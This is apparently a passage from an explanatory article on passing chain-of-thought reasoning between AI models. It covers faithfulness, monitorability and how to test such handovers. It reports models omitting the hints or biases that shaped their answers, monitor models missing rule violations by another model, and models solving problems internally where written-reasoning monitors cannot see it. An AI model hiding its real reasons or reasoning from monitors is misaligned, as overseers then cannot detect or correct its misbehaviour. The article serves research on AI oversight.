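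Seeing a model's reasoning can even make a checker worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulated security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Neither the number of records nor the reason for the difference is public. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI temporarily allowed it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. In other tests, reading the chain of thought has helped the checker.

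### Faithfulness

A handover can't measure faithfulness, because the receiver's behavior depends only on the question, the prefix and the receiver itself. Suppose one provider finds the jacket's price by dividing 84 by 0.7, while another remembers the answer and then writes the same sentences. Any receiver is equally likely to succeed with either text, but only the first is faithful to how its provider found the answer.

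Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something that influences the provider. In an Anthropic experiment that Exame describes, models answered test questions that came with a hint. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

Some researchers don't accept that failing to mention a hint proves a chain of thought unfaithful. Exame also reports work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test counted as faithful by other measures.

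Unmentioned hints make handovers more worrying in one respect. If a hint has shaped the provider's steps without being named in them, the receiver inherits the hint's influence, but nothing in the text it receives shows that the hint existed. An experimenter could test this by giving a misleading hint only to the provider and measuring whether the receiver's answers also shift. No one seems to have run this experiment.

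A chain of thought can leave out some of the provider's reasons even when the provider needed the chain to reach its answer. This weakens one possible defense of the trust argument, which is that a necessary chain should reveal those reasons. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* and similar studies found many chains that weren't needed, and those are the obvious ones to distrust. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found monitoring failures in four Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models even when they needed the chain. For example, a model that assesses loans might have to write out an applicant's debts to add them up, yet never write that the applicant's name affected its decision. A receiver could use the sum without learning about the bias.

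Faithfulness can also change separately from other desirable properties. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) studied models trained to reason more briefly. It measured faithfulness by how well the chain predicts the model's answers to related questions, and monitorability by whether the chain reveals that something influenced the answer. The training mostly lowered faithfulness but mostly preserved monitorability. We could not infer either one from a good transfer score.

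### Reasoning that models do not write down

The receiving model gets only the text, so the trust argument also assumes that the text contains most of the reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading models' chains of thought was a promising but imperfect way to detect misbehavior, and that future development could make it less effective.

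AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties it depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

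One of these trends, that newer models can solve harder problems without written working, is directly relevant to handovers. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI study, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models in the tests managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that researchers at OpenAI found the same general trend in models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. The researchers attribute it to greater ability, architecture, training and pressure to save computing costs, and they caution that it doesn't prove any intent to deceive.

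Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* describes one such change in architecture, which lets a model compute for longer before it writes each token. The model can then do more between written steps, so its written chain of thought may leave more out.

A provider that solves the hard part of a problem internally might write only "so the price is 120". A weaker receiver could use that result but couldn't check or extend it. A receiver with the same ability as the provider could solve the whole problem internally and ignore the prefix, even in a forced answer. Its success would be weaker evidence about the provider's text than the same result from an older model. Experiments on continuing chains of thought have mostly used small open models, so their results may not apply to models with this ability.

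Developers may be able to counteract part of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that restored much of the monitorability of models whose reasoning had become less informative. The method also helped monitors predict the behavior of models without that problem. It is still unclear whether such training makes a chain easier for another model to continue.

### What to test before relying on handovers

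A developer who wants to combine models needs evidence about that particular combination. Each direction of handover counts separately, because the same history can help one receiver and hurt another, as it did when Claude Haiku and Claude Opus took over each other's coding tasks. With *n* models there are therefore *n*(*n* − 1) possible handovers, or twelve for four models. Each model should also resume its own work as a control.

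Every pair of models needs tests with wrong prefixes as well as correct ones. The best wrong prefixes come from the provider's own failures on problems the receiver can normally solve, since inserted errors may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. The developer should count how many of the receiver's correct answers become wrong when it is given the prefix, then subtract the number that become wrong when it tries again without the prefix. General benchmark scores can't replace these tests, because Li and Goyal found that they did not predict how well a model recovers from a wrong prefix.

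A developer needs many tests to show that handovers rarely fail. If a handover fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *N* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*N*. After 100 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3%, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure. Repeated samples from one prefix show how consistent the receiver is on that prefix, but they are not independent evidence about other problems, so the developer needs to test many problems and sample each prefix many times.

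How low the failure rate must be also depends on how often the system switches models. If each handover has a 3% chance of ruining the answer, independently of the others, a chain with ten handovers fails 26% of the time. At 1%, it fails about 10% of the time. These figures assume that no later model repairs the damage. Aggarwal and colleagues tested only single transfers, so their results don't show whether a corrupted conclusion would survive several more.

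The results apply only to the versions tested, since even saved versions of one model can differ widely in recoverability, as Li and Goyal found. A developer who replaced one model in a group of four would have to retest six of the twelve possible handovers.
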